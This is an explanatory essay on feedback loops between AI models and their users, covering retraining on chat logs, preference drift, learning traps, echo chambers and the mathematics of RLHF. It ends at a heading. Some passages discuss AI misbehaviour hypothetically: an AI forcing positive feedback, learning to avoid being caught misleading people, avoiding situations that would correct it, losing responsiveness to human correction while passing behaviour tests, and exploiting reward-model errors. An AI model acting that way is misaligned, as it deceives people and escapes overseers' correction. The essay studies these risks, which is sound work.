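# Feedback loops between AI systems and their users: how training and deployment shape later data and choices

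## How a model and its users learn from each other

An AI system's users supply some of the data its developer uses to build the next version, and the system influences what those users read, write and choose. Both learn, in the sense that their later behaviour depends on what they have observed. This creates a feedback loop, in which the system's outputs change the inputs it later learns from or responds to. *Human-AI Coevolution* (Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2023) describes this loop for recommender systems, the software that suggests videos, products or routes. A recommender trains on users' choices and then influences their next choices, which become data for the next round of training.

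For example, the owner of a small business might ask a chatbot for help with a reminder about an unpaid invoice. The model drafts three polite paragraphs. The owner pastes them into an email, deletes the third, sends the rest and clicks the thumbs-up. The developer's log now holds the question, the draft and the rating, but not the deletion, which the owner made in the email. Some weeks later the developer trains a new version on a large batch of such logs. This click and many others nudge the new version towards three polite paragraphs. If the next owner who asks for a reminder has never written one, they may assume that is what a reminder normally looks like.

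Feedback loops between a medium and its audience existed before computers. Pedreschi and colleagues acknowledge that librarians, friends and television advertisements have always influenced choices, but argue that recommenders magnify pervasiveness, persuasiveness, traceability, speed and complexity. Traceability and speed matter most for retraining, because a platform can record every suggestion and every response to it, and can train on that record with little or no human oversight.

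### The vocabulary of training and use

A language model is a large network of simple processing units, and its *weights* are the numbers that set the strength of the connections between them. Training means adjusting the weights. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers do this in stages. In *pretraining*, they run billions or trillions of examples of text, images or audio through the network over weeks or months to produce a base model with broad knowledge. In *fine-tuning*, they train this model further on smaller, more specific datasets. Some of these datasets contain *preference data*, records of which outputs people chose or rated above others. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses these records to train a model towards outputs that people prefer.

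*Deployment* puts the trained model into use, where its outputs reach people. *Retraining* produces a new version from data gathered since the last deployment. It seldom starts from scratch, because developers can keep a large model up to date by continual fine-tuning, without repeating all of pretraining.

The *context window* is the text a model can use while producing an answer, such as the conversation so far, attached documents and the developer's standing instructions. A user's correction enters the context and affects the next answer. It does not change the model's weights, and it has no effect after the conversation ends unless someone has stored it.

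### What travels round the loop

| From | To | What travels |
|---|---|---|
| Model | User | Text, code, images, recommendations |
| User | Model, in the same conversation | Follow-up questions, corrections, pasted documents |
| User | Developer's log | Conversations, ratings, edits kept or undone, picks among several suggestions |
| Log | Next version of the model | Training examples and reward scores |
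| User | Competing developers | Choice of product, and with it the user's future data |
| User | Public web, then the pretraining of any developer's model | Published writing, code and images, some of it drafted with a model |

Companies' own documents confirm that they use logged chats to train later versions of their models, though users don't see this happen. King, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, read the privacy policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and found that all six companies appear to train on users' chats by default. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* (updated March 2026) states that ChatGPT improves by further training on people's conversations, unless they opt out. According to the same document, if someone who has opted out clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down, the entire conversation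 may still be used for training.

The log is an unrepresentative sample of use, though. Under Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), consumer users choose whether the company may train future models on their chats and coding sessions, but the update doesn't cover business customers or developers who use its API. The people whose behaviour trains the next version therefore may not resemble the people who will use it. Users who give up on a chatbot and move to a rival also stop leaving ratings, so the log increasingly reflects the opinions of those who stayed. It is hard for outsiders to tell how much chats contributed to any particular release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists limited and inconsistent transparency about training data among its evidence gaps.

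Developers can learn from users without ratings, which are the most visible signal. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues at Cursor, a maker of AI coding tools, describe how the company turns ordinary use of its coding model, Composer, into rewards for reinforcement learning. They track whether the model's edits persist in the user's code and whether the user sends a dissatisfied follow-up message. A programmer who undoes a bad edit leaves evidence in the log, even without intending to teach the model anything.

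Published writing reaches training data less directly, and a chatbot's opt-out settings do not cover it. If someone drafts an article with one company's model and posts it, another company may collect the page for pretraining.

### Three timescales

During a conversation, which may last seconds or hours, the model's context changes but its weights stay fixed. Users adapt too, and after two vague answers many will phrase their third question differently. King and colleagues note that some chatbots also store details about a user and use them in later sessions. This extends the loop to weeks or months for that user, still without changing the weights.

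A model's weights change between versions, and the change reaches everyone who gets the new version. The time between versions varies widely. Jackson and colleagues report a cycle of about five hours for Composer. In each cycle, Cursor deploys a version, collects billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from interactions with it, converts users' responses into rewards, updates the weights, tests the result for regressions and deploys again. For Tab, its model for suggesting code as a programmer types, Cursor needed only 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and gather the data for the next training step, which it called fast by the industry's standards. The cycles are short partly because Cursor prefers on-policy data, which come from the same version of the model that is being trained, whereas older data show how people reacted to an earlier version.

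The slowest loop runs across a population over years. People pick up phrases, habits and expectations from models, and developers gather what these people publish for training. Other people, including some who never use a chatbot, also read it and learn from it. No single company operates this loop or keeps a log of it, which makes it by far the hardest of the three to study.

The loops also affect each other, since a correction that a user types to fix one conversation can become a training example for the model's next version.

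### Self-reinforcing and self-correcting feedback

Feedback is self-correcting when each turn of the loop shrinks a deviation and self-reinforcing when each turn enlarges it. As an example of self-correction, suppose readers want answers of about 200 words, the current version of a model writes 400, and each retraining removes half of the excess in response to logged complaints. The next versions write 300, 250 and then 225 words. The excess halves each time because the length readers want stays fixed while the model's answers move towards it. A self-correcting loop can still settle on a bad result. If the feedback had come from raters who favoured 350 words for reasons unrelated to usefulness, the answers would have settled at that length instead.

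Now let users' taste follow what they see. A model writes in two styles, warm and plain, and 55 per cent of its drafts are warm. Each user sees two drafts and keeps one, and the developer trains the next version to reproduce the mix of styles among the kept drafts. When the two drafts differ in style, assume that the user picks the warm one with a probability equal to the current share of warm drafts, since people come to expect what they mostly see. Write p for that share. Pairs of two warm drafts turn up with probability p², mixed pairs with probability 2p(1 − p), and the share in the next version is

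p′ = p² + 2p(1 − p) · p = 3p² − 2p³.

If the share of warm drafts starts at 55 per cent, it rises to 57, 61, 66, 74, 83, 92 and then 98 per cent over seven retrainings. If it starts at 45 per cent, it falls by the same amounts to 2 per cent. Neither style is better in this example, and the early lead determines which one comes to dominate.

In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) analyse a much more general system of this sort. Users pick from two or more candidates, the developer retrains the model on their picks, and users' preferences then drift part of the way towards the average features of the new model's output. Wei and colleagues prove that when the developer trains only on user-picked outputs, an item with a large enough early advantage, both in the model's output and in users' preferences, eventually crowds out all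 the others. Showing users more candidates at a time speeds this up. If the developer also mixes enough reference data (a fixed body of real data that does not depend on the model) into every round, the system converges on the same equilibrium from any starting point.

The two-style example behaves the same way. If half of each training set comes from a fixed archive split evenly between the styles, a model that starts at 90 per cent warm drops to 74, 66, 62, 59 and 56 per cent, on its way to 50. The archive has to supply at least a third of the data to guarantee this return to 50. If it supplies only a tenth, a model that starts at 55 per cent warm rises to about 94 per cent and stops there.

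This all assumes that users' taste moves towards whatever the model produces, but people also get bored. If users tire of the more common style and pick the warm draft with probability 1 − p instead of p, the share falls from 55 per cent to 52.5 and then 51.3, and the loop corrects itself without an archive. The loop's direction therefore depends on whether users grow to like the more common style or tire of it, which the developer may never have measured.

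### Writing the interaction down

Developers' usual methods ignore the mutual influence between a model and its users. A typical recommender estimates each viewer's preferences as though they were fixed, and most simulators used in training treat the available content as fixed too. In *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another*, Dean, Dong and colleagues (2024) proposed that researchers specify the influence in both directions with what they call a formal interaction model. They wrote that the design of AI systems "rarely" accounts for this influence, but softened the wording to "only sometimes" in the 2025 journal version.

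A formal interaction model describes the AI system and each individual user with the same few ingredients. Each has an internal state x, such as a viewer's interests or a recommender's estimate of them. Each receives inputs u and produces outputs y, and a further term w stands for outside disturbances. Two functions connect these quantities at each time step t:

x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t), w(t))

y(t) = g(x(t), u(t), w(t))

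The state update f describes how inputs change the state, and the measurement equation g describes the outputs that an observer can record. The AI system's output is each user's input, and the users' outputs together form the AI system's next input. The user's state must also change in some non-trivial way with the AI system's output, and this is the most important requirement.

Dean and colleagues illustrate this with a bored viewer. The viewer's state x is an attention span, and the recommender's output y is the quality of the video it shows. Attention decays by half at each step and good videos replenish it, so the next attention span is 0.5x + y. Watch time is quality multiplied by attention, yx. If quality holds at 1, attention and watch time both settle at 2. If the platform then cuts quality to 0.5, watch time at first drops only to 1, because the viewer still has the attention that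 the better videos built up. It then falls through 0.75 and 0.63 towards 0.5. An experiment that stopped after one video would show a loss of half, but the eventual loss is three quarters.

If attention did not depend on quality, the equations would no longer count as a formal interaction model, or only as a trivial one. For the same reason, Dean and colleagues exclude from their survey some well-known simulations in which a recommender keeps revising its estimate of viewers whose tastes never change. These are still feedback loops, because the recommender's choices determine which reactions it can learn from, but the stricter definition covers only loops in which the person changes too.

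It also covers only individuals, whereas other researchers model whole populations. *Human–AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse* (Wu, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reduces the slowest of the three loops to three variables: human cognition, data quality and model capability. In its simulation, growing reliance on AI can tip the system into an equilibrium with little diversity. This result follows from the model's equations, and measurements would be needed to determine where any real population stands.

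The field is weakest at measurement. Dean and colleagues identify four uses for formal interaction models: specifying interactions so that simulators can reproduce them, monitoring real interactions, anticipating the effects of a change, and controlling those effects. They find that work on recommenders has concentrated on anticipating and controlling effects. Monitoring requires data that platforms rarely release. Pedreschi and colleagues ask for records of what the platform recommended, how users reacted, and how the platform retrained on those reactions, for every turn of the loop. Typical datasets contain only the users' choices, and researchers outside the platforms had no information on how often platforms retrained their models.

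Even without such data, the notation shows three ways someone could try to control a loop. They could make the learner update less strongly, which changes f, change what reaches the learner, which changes u, or remove options, which limits what g can return.

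## Three kinds of intervention on a learner

These three changes are easiest to define for a learner that chooses again and again from the same short list of actions. Call the list A. For each action on it, the learner holds an estimate z of what the action pays, and in every round it picks the action with the highest estimate. Some results then reach it. When it observes a result x for an action, it moves its estimate for that action part of the way towards x:

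z′ = (1 − α)z + αx.

The update rate α lies between 0 and 1. At 0 the estimate never changes, and at 1 the latest result replaces it. The evidence E is the set of all results that reach the learner in a round. Often E contains only the result of the action just taken, so the learner's earlier choices determine what it can find out.

Attenuating updating means lowering α, either for all evidence or for some of it. Altering inputs means changing E while leaving α and A unchanged, for example by adding or withholding results. Removing options means shrinking A, or making an action so unlikely that it is effectively unavailable.

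| Kind | What changes | Example with a machine | Example with a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attenuating updating | α | A developer lowers the learning rate (the size of each training step) or freezes some weights | A reader still sees a newspaper's stories but no longer trusts them |
| Altering inputs | E | A developer filters the training data | A platform curates the reader's feed |
| Removing options | A | A supervising program disables some of a robot's moves | A shop withdraws a product |

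This three-way division is an analytic tool, not a standard taxonomy, and other researchers divide interventions differently. *Changing the Game* (Eshaghi Gordji, Abounoori and Berahman, 2026) examines how a policy can dislodge an entrenched outcome, and distinguishes policies that change payoffs, add an action, delete one, or replace one with another. Deleting an action is the same as removing an option, but adding one fits none of the three kinds. Changing payoffs would count as altering inputs, because the learner receives different results, although it changes the world as well as the learner's view of it.

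### A safe option and a risky one

Suppose a safe option always gives a reward of 0.4, while a risky option gives 3 or −1 with equal probability. The risky option averages 1.0, so a learner with accurate estimates would always choose it. Now consider a learner that starts with the correct value for the safe option but an estimate of 0.5 for the risky one. It tries the risky option because 0.5 is higher than 0.4, and happens to get −1 the first time.

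At an update rate of 0.5, the estimate becomes 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × (−1) = −0.25. This is below 0.4, so the learner switches to the safe option. Because the safe option gives no information about the risky one, the estimate stays at −0.25 and the learner never tries the risky option again. It earns 0.4 a round from then on, less than half of what was available.

At a rate of 0.05, the same loss lowers the estimate only to 0.95 × 0.5 + 0.05 × (−1) = 0.425, and the learner keeps trying the option. A second loss in a row would lower the estimate to 0.354 and end the trials. At a rate of 0.01, ending them would take seven straight losses. But slow updating also keeps the learner on a bad option for longer. If a learner expects 2 from an option that loses 1 every time, it gives up after two trials at a rate of 0.5, but only after fifteen at a rate of 0.05.

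Another intervention changes the learner's inputs and keeps the rate at 0.5. In every round, the learner also sees what the risky option paid somebody else. If the other person gets 3, the learner's estimate rises from −0.25 to 1.375, and it tries the risky option again. If the other person gets −1, the estimate falls further, but a new result arrives in the next round, and a single 3 always lifts the estimate to at least 1. The learner no longer gets stuck, although it still overreacts. In the long run, its estimate is equally likely to lie anywhere between −1 and 3, so it picks the safe option in 35 per cent of rounds and earns an average of 0.79 a round. Lowering the rate to 0.05 as well cuts the share of safe rounds to about 3 per cent.

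The third intervention withdraws the risky option. Every learner now earns 0.4, whatever its update rate and whatever it sees. If a learner still sees other people's results, its estimate of the risky option will drift towards 1.0, but its choices will not change. An observer cannot distinguish this learner from the one that gave up after a single loss, because both pick the safe option in every round. If somebody restores the risky option, a learner with an estimate of 0.425 takes it immediately, while one with an estimate of −0.25 keeps picking the safe option.

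Withdrawing the safe option has the opposite effect. The stuck learner has to try the risky option again, and prefers it as soon as it yields 3.

### The hot stove effect

Denrell and March (2001) named this trap the hot stove effect in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*. The name comes from Mark Twain's remark, recounted in Fujikawa's *On the relative importance of the hot stove effect*, that a cat that has jumped on a hot stove will never jump on a stove again, even a cold one. A learner that repeats what went well keeps sampling the options it overrates, which corrects the error, but it stops sampling the options it underrates, so those errors last. Denrell and March show that this biases learners against risky and novel options. They also show that slower or less precise adaptation reduces the bias, but point out that it makes the learner persist longer with poor options.

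The bias can appear even if the learner never avoids an option completely. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, considers a learner who samples an option twice, then takes ten more samples if the average so far is positive but only one more if it is negative. The true average is zero and the standard deviation is 1. Although the learner averages everything it has seen, the expected final average is −0.141, and about 59 per cent of learners end up below zero. This happens because ten more samples dilute a lucky start, while one more sample dilutes an unlucky one much less. A starting average of 1 shrinks to an expected 1/6, whereas a starting average of −1 shrinks only to −2/3.

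Better reasoning doesn't fully remove the problem. Denrell proves that Bayesian learners, who weigh each sample correctly against their prior beliefs, are right on average, but that under common assumptions most of them end up with estimates that are too low, offset by a minority with large overestimates. An earlier paper, *Adaptive Learning and Risk Taking* (2007), shows that someone with no dislike of risk can learn to prefer a sure thing to a gamble with the same average, even while following the best possible policy for learning. We therefore can't infer from a biased belief that the learner updates badly, because the bias may come entirely from which evidence the learner received.

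Rich and Gureckis (2015), in *The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It*, tested a more complicated version on 101 people. The participants played beekeepers who decided, hive by hive, whether to harvest honey. The bees varied in four features, such as stripes and antennae, and were dangerous only if they had a particular combination of two. One group saw the outcome for every hive, including those they avoided, and the other saw outcomes only for the hives they harvested. In a later test without feedback, the group with full information chose correctly 81.5 per cent of the time, against 71.5 per cent for the other group. Many in the group with less information seem to have settled on one of the two relevant features and avoided every bee that had it, including harmless ones. The group with full information did not earn significantly more, however, partly because a few of its members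 harvested almost everything.

In their computer simulations of the same kind of task, the learner didn't fall into the trap when it received the same amount of feedback, but on randomly chosen trials. The trap therefore came from the link between choices and evidence, not from a shortage of evidence. Rich and Gureckis also stopped the simulated learner from shifting its attention between features, which is a form of attenuated updating. When the learner received feedback only on its own choices, this removed the lasting bias, though the learner took longer to recognise bad options. When it received full feedback, the same change made it perform worse.

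The evidence for the basic effect in people is less clear than the mathematics. Rich and Gureckis remark that the original version, with a single uncertain option, has been surprisingly hard to produce in the laboratory. The web page *Hot Stove Effect*, a summary of this research, cites field data showing that managers who had worked at firms that went bankrupt or suffered other financial shocks later borrowed and invested less. This fits the theory, but the managers may also have learned something true about the dangers of debt.

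Another intervention is to show learners other people's results. In *Observing others' behavior and risk taking in decisions from experience* (Yechiam, Druyan and Ert, 2008), 100 students each made 400 choices between a safer and a riskier option. Those who could see another student's choices and results took more risks than those who worked alone, especially when large losses were rare. In a second study, with 32 students, those who watched took more risks than those who knew they were being watched, which suggests that the information mattered more than the audience. In both studies, the extra evidence made the riskier option more vivid and moved students towards it, although its average result was slightly worse (−2.5 against −2) and the screen displayed the true odds throughout.

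### Epistemic bubbles and echo chambers

A person who distrusts and avoids strangers after one bad experience is in the same position as the cat. Meeting a few honest strangers would probably help. It might not help someone who has learned from trusted friends that strangers act honest in order to deceive. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen draws this distinction for whole communities in *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles* (2018). The paper defines an epistemic bubble as a network that leaves out relevant voices, often by accident, as when people get their news from friends who happen to think alike. It defines an echo chamber as a community that actively discredits outsiders, so that members distrust outsiders even when they hear them.

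Nguyen uses no equations, but trust can enter the update rule as a weight. Each source has a weight w, and the learner updates at the rate αw on evidence from that source. Suppose somebody is 90 per cent confident in a claim, α is 0.5, and an outsider reports that the claim is false, which counts as a result of 0. A member of a bubble has never heard the report but would give it full weight, so hearing it would lower their confidence from 0.9 to 0.45. A member of an echo chamber gives outsiders a weight of 0, so their confidence stays at 0.9 however many such reports arrive. A bubble therefore alters the learner's inputs, while an echo chamber weakens updates from some sources.

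Exposure can also backfire. Nguyen imagines a cult leader who teaches that ghosts from Mars control everybody outside the group, and that outsiders will therefore deny that the ghosts exist. When outsiders do deny it, the leader's prediction comes true and the followers trust the leader more. The philosopher Endre Begby calls this evidential pre-emption. It corresponds to a negative weight in the update rule. At w = −0.1, for example, the outsider's report raises confidence from 0.9 to 0.945. This is more than attenuation because the same evidence now moves the belief in the opposite direction, and the threefold sorting has no separate name for it.

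So Nguyen recommends exposure to the missing voices for people in a bubble, and repairing trust for people in an echo chamber. The main example of repairing trust is Derek Black, who grew up in a neo-Nazi family and became a star of white nationalist radio as a teenager. At college, a Jewish student named Matthew Stevenson kept inviting Black to Shabbat dinners and gradually won Black's trust. Black eventually left the movement and spent years rebuilding a view of the world from sources the movement had taught its members to reject. One case can't show how often this works, and Nguyen leaves open how anyone could cultivate such trust reliably.

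Nguyen's argument about echo chambers is mainly conceptual and gives limited evidence of how common they are. Its empirical support comes largely from a 2008 study by Kathleen Hall Jamieson and Joseph Cappella of American conservative media, including Rush Limbaugh's radio show, whose listeners kept their beliefs despite frequent contact with opposing views. Nguyen also grants that a community can both leave out outside voices and discredit them, so anyone who wants to help such a community has to find out how much it does of each.

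### A test for each kind

A tester can detect attenuated updating by giving the learner a fixed piece of evidence and measuring how far its estimate moves, as a fraction of the gap between the evidence and the old estimate. In the two-option example, a result of −1 moved the faster learner's estimate from 0.5 to −0.25. That is a change of 0.75 across a gap of 1.5, so its update rate is 0.5. The slower learner's estimate moved 0.075, so its rate is 0.05. Repeating the test with the same evidence from different sources shows whether the learner distrusts a particular source. With people, the tester usually has to rely on their stated beliefs or next choices, which are rougher measures than an estimate in an equation.

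Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026), in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, propose much the same test for AI systems that can modify how they learn. A tester would train the system on a fixed batch of corrections and measure how much its outputs or internal representations change. Alternatively, the tester could check whether the system can unlearn a chosen behaviour within a fixed limit on examples and computing. They worry that a system could stay responsive to reward for its tasks while the weight it gives to human correction shrinks towards zero. Such a system could pass every test of its present behaviour even though it had become very hard to correct.

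They illustrate this with a small experiment on artificial data. A learner trained past a set limit classified new examples about as accurately as one that stopped at the limit (91.5 against 91.7 per cent), but gained 11.8 per cent less from the same correction. Both gains were tiny, about half a percentage point of accuracy, and the difference between them was far smaller than the variation from run to run. The experiment usefully demonstrates the method, but it is weak evidence that the effect is real.

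To test for altered inputs, the tester compares what reached the learner with what would have reached it otherwise, then supplies whatever was missing. If the learner now moves by its usual fraction, the inputs were the problem. Both steps matter. Nguyen criticises researchers who concluded that echo chambers don't exist because liberals and conservatives visit many of the same news sites. Their data cover only the first step, so they are evidence against bubbles but don't measure how much readers trust what they find on those sites.

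Making the missing action as attractive as possible tests whether the option has been removed or the learner is just avoiding it. With a known bonus of 1 for trying the risky option, the stuck learner expects −0.25 + 1 = 0.75 from it, which is more than 0.4, so it tries the option. If the option has been removed, no bonus will make the learner take it. The same test distinguishes a customer who dislikes a product from one who can't find it in the shops.

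### Cases that fall between the kinds

Removing an option usually also removes the evidence about it. This is a familiar problem in reinforcement learning, where a program called an agent tries actions and learns from the rewards. Standard proofs that an agent will find the best policy assume it has some chance of trying every action in every situation. Chen (2023), in *Constrained Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Optimality Preservation*, notes that most methods for keeping agents away from unsafe actions permanently block a given action in a given situation. The agent then never learns what the blocked action was worth and may end up with a worse policy than it could have found.

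Chen's alternative is to let the block depend on how the agent reached its current state. For example, a robot on a four-by-four grid might have a faulty motor, so its operator forbids two consecutive moves to the right. If the robot has just entered a square by moving right, it can't move right again, but if it came from below, it can. Over many attempts, it can therefore still learn the value of moving right in each square. A stricter rule, which allows a move to the right only after two moves up, would prevent the robot from ever moving right in the bottom two rows, so it couldn't learn the value of doing so there. Chen derives a condition for checking in advance whether a rule preserves the best policy, but it applies only when the environment is fully known and deterministic.

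Such cases are best classified by what the intervention changes directly. Blocking a move directly shrinks A, and E shrinks as a result. An operator can separate the two effects by keeping the move blocked while still supplying evidence about it, for instance from a simulator or another robot. Anyone who removes an option and later wants to know whether that was wise will need such a source.

Distrust of one source is harder to classify. If a learner gives a source zero weight, the learner's estimates will be the same as if a filter had blocked that source's reports. Similarly, giving a training example zero weight has the same effect on a model as deleting it from the dataset. The distinction between distrust and filtering still matters when someone tries to undo the change. Removing the filter helps a reader who never saw the reports, while a reader who saw and dismissed them may be helped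 by hearing the same facts from someone they trust.

One kind can also turn into another. A company that floods a website with fake reviews alters the inputs of the site's readers. Readers who notice will probably stop believing any of the site's reviews, including the honest ones, which attenuates their updating. A single technique can belong to different kinds for different learners, as RLHF does for a model and its users.

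No sharp line separates an unlikely option from an unavailable one. If an app moves a setting from its front page to a menu three levels down, some people will still find it. Denrell's result about reduced sampling suggests that even a partial drop in use can bias what people believe about the setting. It therefore makes sense to report how far the probability of an action has fallen, as well as whether it has reached zero.

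### When each kind helps or harms

Each of the three kinds of intervention can help or harm a learner, depending on the circumstances. Nguyen observes that a German opponent of the Nazis in the 1930s would have done well to distrust most of the people around them, though the same distrust traps a member of an echo chamber. Adding other people's results to a learner's inputs helped in the two-option example but led Yechiam and colleagues' students towards the worse option.

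Removing an option can get people out of a bad arrangement when incentives fail to. In an example from Eshaghi Gordji and colleagues, two parties each earn 3 if both keep an old standard and 5 if both adopt a new one, but a party that switches alone earns only 1, so neither wants to move first. A bonus of less than 2 for switching doesn't change this, but withdrawing the old standard makes both switch and earn 5. This assumes that whoever withdraws the standard knows the payoffs. A regulator who banned the risky option in the earlier example after seeing its first loss would have locked everyone into 0.4.

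Updating poses the same dilemma, which the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes examines in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025) for a hypothetical advanced AI whose design resembles the brain's. He supposes that the AI has two learning processes. Through one, it learns how the world works. The other adjusts its desires to fit a reward function, the formula that scores outcomes in training. The longer the second process runs, the more closely the desires match the formula, including its mistakes. For example, if the formula rewards positive feedback from people, the AI may come to favour plans that force people to give it. Byrnes calls this over-sculpting.

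Byrnes doubts that it would work to set the update rate for desires to zero at a single point and let the system go on learning about the world, because the system may not learn the right desire first. It would probably learn "don't get caught misleading people" before "don't mislead people", since getting caught has immediate consequences. Stopping only certain updates seems more promising to Byrnes, who suggests that human compassion works somewhat like this. In this hypothesis about the brain, which Byrnes presents as simplified, people revise their feelings about others mainly when those others are present, so they don't gradually learn to cheat absent friends whenever they can get away with it.

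Under-sculpting also has dangers. The desires that remain depend on when updating stopped and what the system happened to have learned by then. More seriously, a desire for something like "human flourishing" rests on a loose set of associations, which may no longer fit together once new technology or ideas appear. A person in an unfamiliar situation can keep consulting their own moral reactions. A system whose desires no longer update may have nothing comparable to consult, and Byrnes expects it to make blatant mistakes. A reader replied beneath the essay that current language models already reason quite well about strange moral cases, using intuitions they have picked up from human writing. Byrnes answers this sort of objection by saying that such cases aren't really new to the models, because the internet is full of science fiction. Neither side has a decisive test, and Byrnes offers no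 way to avoid choosing between the two dangers.

Some learners deliberately limit their own updating. Byrnes has always avoided cigarettes so that he won't acquire a desire for them. He is like a learner in the two-option example who refuses to sample an option because the results would change its preferences too much. An AI system might likewise avoid situations that would change what it wants. For its programmers, this would be welcome if its current desires were good, but dangerous if it avoided situations that would have corrected it.

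## How RLHF acts on the model and on its users

RLHF, which trains a model towards outputs that people prefer, contains all three kinds of intervention on the model. It also affects the users who read the model's answers and the raters whose comparisons the developer uses to train the model.

### From comparisons to rewards

RLHF starts with a model that the developer has already fine-tuned to follow instructions, using examples of good answers. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes two further steps. First, the developer collects people's comparisons of the model's answers and trains a reward model on them. The developer then trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

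Take the request for an invoice reminder again. Suppose the model writes a formal draft half the time, a friendly one 30 per cent of the time and a brief one 20 per cent of the time. The developer samples pairs of drafts and asks raters which they prefer. The reward model, usually a language model adapted to output a single number, has to turn these choices into a score r for each draft. It relies on the Bradley-Terry formula, which links two scores to the probability that a rater prefers draft i to draft j:

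P(i preferred to j) = exp(rᵢ) / (exp(rᵢ) + exp(rⱼ)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rᵢ − rⱼ))).

Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding 10 to all of them changes nothing. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. For each comparison, the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the formula gave the chosen draft. If the scores imply a 73 per cent chance that a rater picks the brief draft, the loss is 0.31 if the rater picks it and 1.31 if the rater picks the other one.

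Suppose the reward model scores the formal draft 0, the friendly one 1 and the brief one 2. By the formula, 73 per cent of raters prefer friendly to formal, 73 per cent prefer brief to friendly, and 88 per cent prefer brief to formal. The raters therefore disagree quite a lot, and more than a quarter of them prefer the friendly draft to the brief one.

### The KL penalty and the optimum

The reward model only approximates what people want. If the developer trains the language model solely to maximise the reward model's score, too much optimisation leads it to exploit the reward model's errors. Lambert describes a 2022 experiment in which Bai and colleagues split a set of comparisons in half, fitted a separate reward model to each half, and trained a language model against one of the reward models. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains on that reward model no longer carried over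 to the other.

Most RLHF systems therefore include a KL penalty, a cost for moving away from a reference model, which is usually the model as it was before this stage. Write π(y) for the trained model's probability of giving answer y, and π_ref(y) for the reference model's. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart the two are:

KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π_ref(y)).

It is zero when the two models behave identically, and grows especially fast when the trained model often gives answers that the reference model almost never gave. Training then maximises

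average reward − κ · KL(π‖π_ref),

where κ sets the weight of the penalty. The best possible solution has a simple form:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/κ) / Z.

Under π*, each answer's probability is its reference probability times exp(reward/κ), divided by Z, the sum of these products over all answers, so that the probabilities add up to 1. This is the optimum because the objective can be written in terms of π* as κ log Z − κ · KL(π‖π*). The first term is fixed, and the second lowers the objective unless π equals π*.

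| Draft | Reference probability | Reward | Optimum at κ = 1 | Optimum at κ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal | 0.5 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.0001 |
| Friendly | 0.3 | 1 | 0.29 | 0.01 |
| Brief | 0.2 | 2 | 0.53 | 0.99 |

At κ = 1, a model that stays at the reference gets an average reward of 0.7 and no penalty. A model that always writes the brief draft gets a reward of 2 minus a penalty of 1.61, or 0.39. The mixture in the table scores 1.03, higher than either. At κ = 0.2, the penalty for always writing the brief draft drops to 0.32, and the optimal model writes it almost every time.

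These figures assume that training can set each draft's probability separately. In practice, a model uses the same weights for every prompt and its training may stop early, so it will only approximate the figures.

### The three kinds inside one procedure

The KL penalty reduces how much the model updates. According to the formula, training adds (rᵢ − rⱼ)/κ to the log odds between two drafts. The gap of 2 between the brief and the formal draft therefore moves their log odds by 2 at κ = 1 and by 10 at κ = 0.2, even though the evidence from raters is the same.

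Unlike the update rate α, though, the penalty fixes a point at which the model stops, no matter how long training runs. A learner with a small α moves slowly, but if the same evidence keeps arriving, it ends up in the same place as a fast one. The stopping point stays fixed only while the reference does, and Lambert notes that developers sometimes use an earlier checkpoint from reinforcement learning as the reference. If a developer makes each newly trained model the reference for the next round and the rewards don't change, the penalty only slows the model down. Five rounds at κ = 1 then lead to exactly the same probabilities as one round at κ = 0.2.

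The choice of prompts and raters alters the model's inputs, since different raters would produce different scores. This effect is hard to distinguish from attenuation by looking at the trained model. If the raters chose the brief draft over the friendly one 55 per cent of the time instead of 73, the fitted gap between the two scores would shrink from 1 to 0.2. Because the optimum depends only on reward divided by κ, this would have the same effect on that pair as multiplying κ by five. The developer can check which of the two happened, because it holds the comparisons and set κ, but an outsider who sees only the model's answers can't.

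At κ = 0.2, RLHF also effectively removes an option. The formal draft still has a positive probability, but it turns up only about once in 8,900 requests, so raters, like users, will hardly ever see it. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) correctly proves that if the reference model gives every answer a positive probability, so does the optimum. Its conclusion that the penalty prevents a collapse onto a few answers is too reassuring, because that probability can be very small. If people's tastes later shifted towards formality, new comparisons of the model's drafts would contain almost no evidence of the shift, just as the learner that settled on the safe option stopped getting data on the risky one.

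The same arithmetic turns a modest majority preference into nearly uniform output. Suppose the reference model uses two words equally often and 60 per cent of people prefer one of them. At κ = 1 the optimal model uses that word 60 per cent of the time, which matches the population. The share rises to 88 per cent at κ = 0.2 and 98 per cent at κ = 0.1. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) points out that even when people barely care which of two synonyms a sentence contains, the optimal model picks one of them nearly every time.

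*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the loss of variety to the goal of maximising average reward. The penalty opposes that goal, so it is not to blame for the loss. However, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, show that with a weak penalty the optimum itself tends to concentrate on few answers, so a better training algorithm would only reach the narrow result more reliably. Changing κ also cannot add variety between equally good answers, because two drafts with the same reward keep the relative odds they had in the reference model.

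### How much variety models lose

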